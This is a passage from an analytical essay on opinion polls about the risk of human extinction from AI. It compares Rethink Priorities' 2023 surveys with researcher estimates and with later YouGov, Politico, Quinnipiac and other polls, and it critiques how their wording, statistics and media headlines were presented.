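Researchers' percentages also have problems. A third group of 661 researchers estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high as for the general question, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome and so can't be more probable than all of them together. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov had also seen in its April survey.

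People who work on reducing the risks gave much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their question covered every cause, not only AI. Some stressed that they considered disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10%. They were also a selected group, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it.

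| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, June poll | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
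| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The public's median estimate falls between those of the researchers and the safety leaders. The public's mean of 26% is coincidentally close to the safety leaders' median of 25%, but a mean and a median aren't directly comparable.

In its June report, Rethink Priorities compared the public's estimates with those of well-known individuals, which ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. It concluded that the public was not obviously out of step with people concerned about AI risk, though almost any estimate would have fallen within such a wide range.

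No later poll appears to have asked a national sample of US adults for a percentage, though one could easily have been missed among the many polls on AI. In 2026, the Harvard audience's median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. But they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and people who attend a talk about extinction from AI are a poor guide to national opinion.

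## How the figures were cited, and why other polls report different ones

On 28 September 2023, Rethink Priorities sent journalists a press release on both polls, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. The extinction figures appear further down the release, in bullet points. For the April poll, it lists the 4% who named AI as the most likely cause of extinction and the shares who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 and 50 years. For the June poll, it gives the mode, median and mean.

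Leading with regulation was defensible because the question was fairly simple and the result was clear. An estimated 70% of adults in April thought AI should be regulated, and 21% thought it should not. No single figure summarizes the answers about extinction as well. Rethink Priorities also attributed each number to the correct poll, but it left out the fieldwork dates, so a journalist relying only on the release could easily have thought both polls were new.

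The release also seems to contain an error. In it, Rethink Priorities put the share of people who disagreed with the CAIS statement because AI was "not yet a threat" at 7.9%. In the full report that share is 21.6%, and 7.9% is the share who gave this reason and also said that other problems mattered more.

In their British report of October 2024, Elsey and Moss left out the mean of the US answers, which fits their earlier warning that the mean describes such answers badly. The introduction gives the mode and the median, but the discussion gives only the median. The median alone has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show people who read only the discussion how many answers were near zero. Both passages give the country and the 2100 time limit, but not the year of the poll.

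### How others used the figures

The research group AI Impacts was more sceptical. Its review of some 28 surveys, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), gives the 15% median alongside a median of 1% from another survey, presumably the one by Dupont and colleagues, though it names neither pollster at that point. The review calls such results "striking but misleading" and concludes that people's true estimates, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15%, because people see several other risks as bigger.

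The argument has some force. Suppose someone gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and considers nuclear war, climate change and pandemics at least as dangerous. If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is at least

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%.

The typical American is unlikely to expect roughly even odds of extinction by 2100. But the calculation that gives those odds combines answers from different people, since nobody in the June poll compared AI with other threats. It also assumes that people's percentages are consistent with each other, and many respondents had probably never checked whether theirs were. The calculation is therefore a better reason to doubt that the 15% measures what people believe than to replace it with a lower number.

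AI Impacts adds in a footnote that Rethink Priorities and two other pollsters "may have agendas too". The suspicion is fair, since Elsey and Moss hoped their estimates would inform advocacy on reducing AI risk. But an organization trying to exaggerate public fear would have had little reason to publicize the 4% figure, or to word its question about a pause in a way that produced less support than YouGov found.

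*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about AI should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, partly because, according to opinion research, the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. The paper gives no percentage, date or question for this claim. The 9% from the April poll would support it, but the 26% from the June poll would cast doubt on it. The paper's own experiment is better evidence for its advice. It tested messages on 1,063 people, and the messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

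It is unclear how many journalists used Rethink Priorities' figures. Writers who wanted a striking number already had YouGov's 46%. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used it in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, published in May 2023, before the June poll. The article suggests that people who talk about existential risk from AI might no longer need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. It gives the poll's month, sample size and list of other threats, and takes the 46% only "at face value". But it describes the 46% as "concerned" or "very concerned", when the weaker of YouGov's two options was "somewhat concerned".

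### Opposite headlines from accurate figures

An editor could print any of these invented headlines without getting a number wrong:

| Possible headline | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Only 4% of Americans name AI as the top extinction threat | April poll, one choice from a list, no time limit |
| One in eleven Americans thinks AI could well wipe us out within ten years | April poll, the 9% who answered "moderately likely" or higher |
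| Americans' most common estimate of extinction risk from AI is 1% | June poll, mode, by 2100 |
| Average American sees a 26% chance of extinction from AI | June poll, mean, by 2100 |

Writing in the second headline that one in eleven *expects* extinction would be wrong, because people can call something moderately likely and still think it probably won't happen. Combining the first and last headlines into "Americans rank AI last but give it a 26% chance" would be worse, because it suggests that the same people gave every other threat more than 26%, and Rethink Priorities never asked for those percentages.

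A faithful citation has to make clear who was surveyed and when, what the question was, including any time limit, and how far the answers were spread out. The summary of the April report is a good example of the first part, as Rethink Priorities gives the date, the sample size and the weighting. For the June poll, one sentence is enough:

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults online on 2–3 June 2023, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After weighting the responses to represent the population, it estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was around 1%.

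Writers should report the April ranking in a separate sentence and mention that respondents could pick only one threat. If they have room for only one June number, they should use the median and add that answers varied widely.

### Why later polls report larger numbers

Later pollsters have reported much higher figures, but they asked different questions. YouGov (2025) asked about likelihood in a survey for Yahoo, as did the online magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The London firm Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked how large the risk was. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

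| Poll | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
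| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

None of these figures refers to a specific time period. In the April poll, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled between the 10-year and the 50-year question, so asking without a time limit could well raise it further.

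Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with. It asked about concern that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and people can be concerned about something they consider very improbable. The 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, compared with 33% for AI agents acting on their own. International Business Times reported the concern as fear in its headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

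Politico's 63% adds together three answers. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without those who called it moderate, the figure would be 37%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

People may use "at least a moderate risk" differently from "at least moderately likely", the similar wording behind the 22% in the April poll. Someone could call extinction "only slightly likely" and still consider a slight chance of everyone dying a moderate risk, or a very large one. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, since people may have meant either that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity or that it almost certainly will.

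Journalists made the result sound stronger. The Express Tribune wrote that Americans "see risk", while Common Dreams titled its article *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) described the same poll for the technology site Futurism in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a moderate risk in something, such as driving, without being terrified of it.

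The two polls about likelihood are the hardest to reconcile, because 53% answered "likely" in October 2025 and only 27% did the following summer. The wording may explain part of the difference, since someone could believe that AI will destroy humanity by ruining civilization or making people helpless without believing that everyone will die. The Argument also surveyed registered voters, not all adults. Its 27% is the only one of the four figures close to the April poll's 22%, and its question is also the most similar, because both asked how likely AI was to cause extinction.

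Here too, headlines changed the meaning. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported Yahoo's result as most Americans thinking that AI "will" destroy humanity one day. The Argument weakened "likely" to "could" in its own title, and based "don't care" on a question about voters' two most important issues. Only 6% of voters listed AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list it. Many of that 25% may care a good deal about AI but care more about two other issues.

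The timing of the September polls also matters. The week before Politico's poll came out, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging leading companies to cooperate to slow AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Public First began its survey soon afterwards. Quinnipiac opened its release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

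These warnings could have raised the figures, for a few weeks or permanently. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on another September poll, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which need not mean extinction.

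### What changed when the question stayed the same

Repeating a question is the best way to separate a change in opinion from a change in wording. YouGov (2023) asked people on 3 April how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. The marketing site MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more results the following summer.

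| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the first 20 months, then regained most of that. The rise from 37% to 43% is only just larger than sampling error would normally explain. If the March survey had the same margin of error as the June 2025 survey, about 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points.

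Pessimism about AI in general grew faster. The share of people who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

These results make it unlikely that Yahoo's 53% reflects a surge in fear of extinction. Four months earlier, only 43% had been even somewhat concerned about it. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but it would be odd if more people thought extinction likely than were concerned about it. When YouGov asked both questions in one survey in April 2023, nearly equal shares thought it likely and were concerned about it.

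By September 2026, YouGov found, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had hardly moved, at 44%. The effect on the national figure depends on how many people belong to each group and on what everyone else thinks. Suppose that liberals are 25% of adults, conservatives 35%, and moderates and the undecided the remaining 40%. If half of that last group were concerned, the national figure would be

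0.25 × 61% + 0.35 × 44% + 0.40 × 50% ≈ 51%.

That would be five points more than in April 2023. Even if every moderate and undecided person were concerned, the total would be about 71%, below Quinnipiac's 73%. Unless opinion jumped within a few weeks, the difference in wording must explain much of the gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73%.

The political divide also appears in other September polls. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

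The divide may have arisen because some of Trump's supporters followed him when, as president, he dismissed warnings about existential risk. Another possible reason is that Democrats have become warier of technology in general. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Many of them may have been thinking of AI anyway, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.
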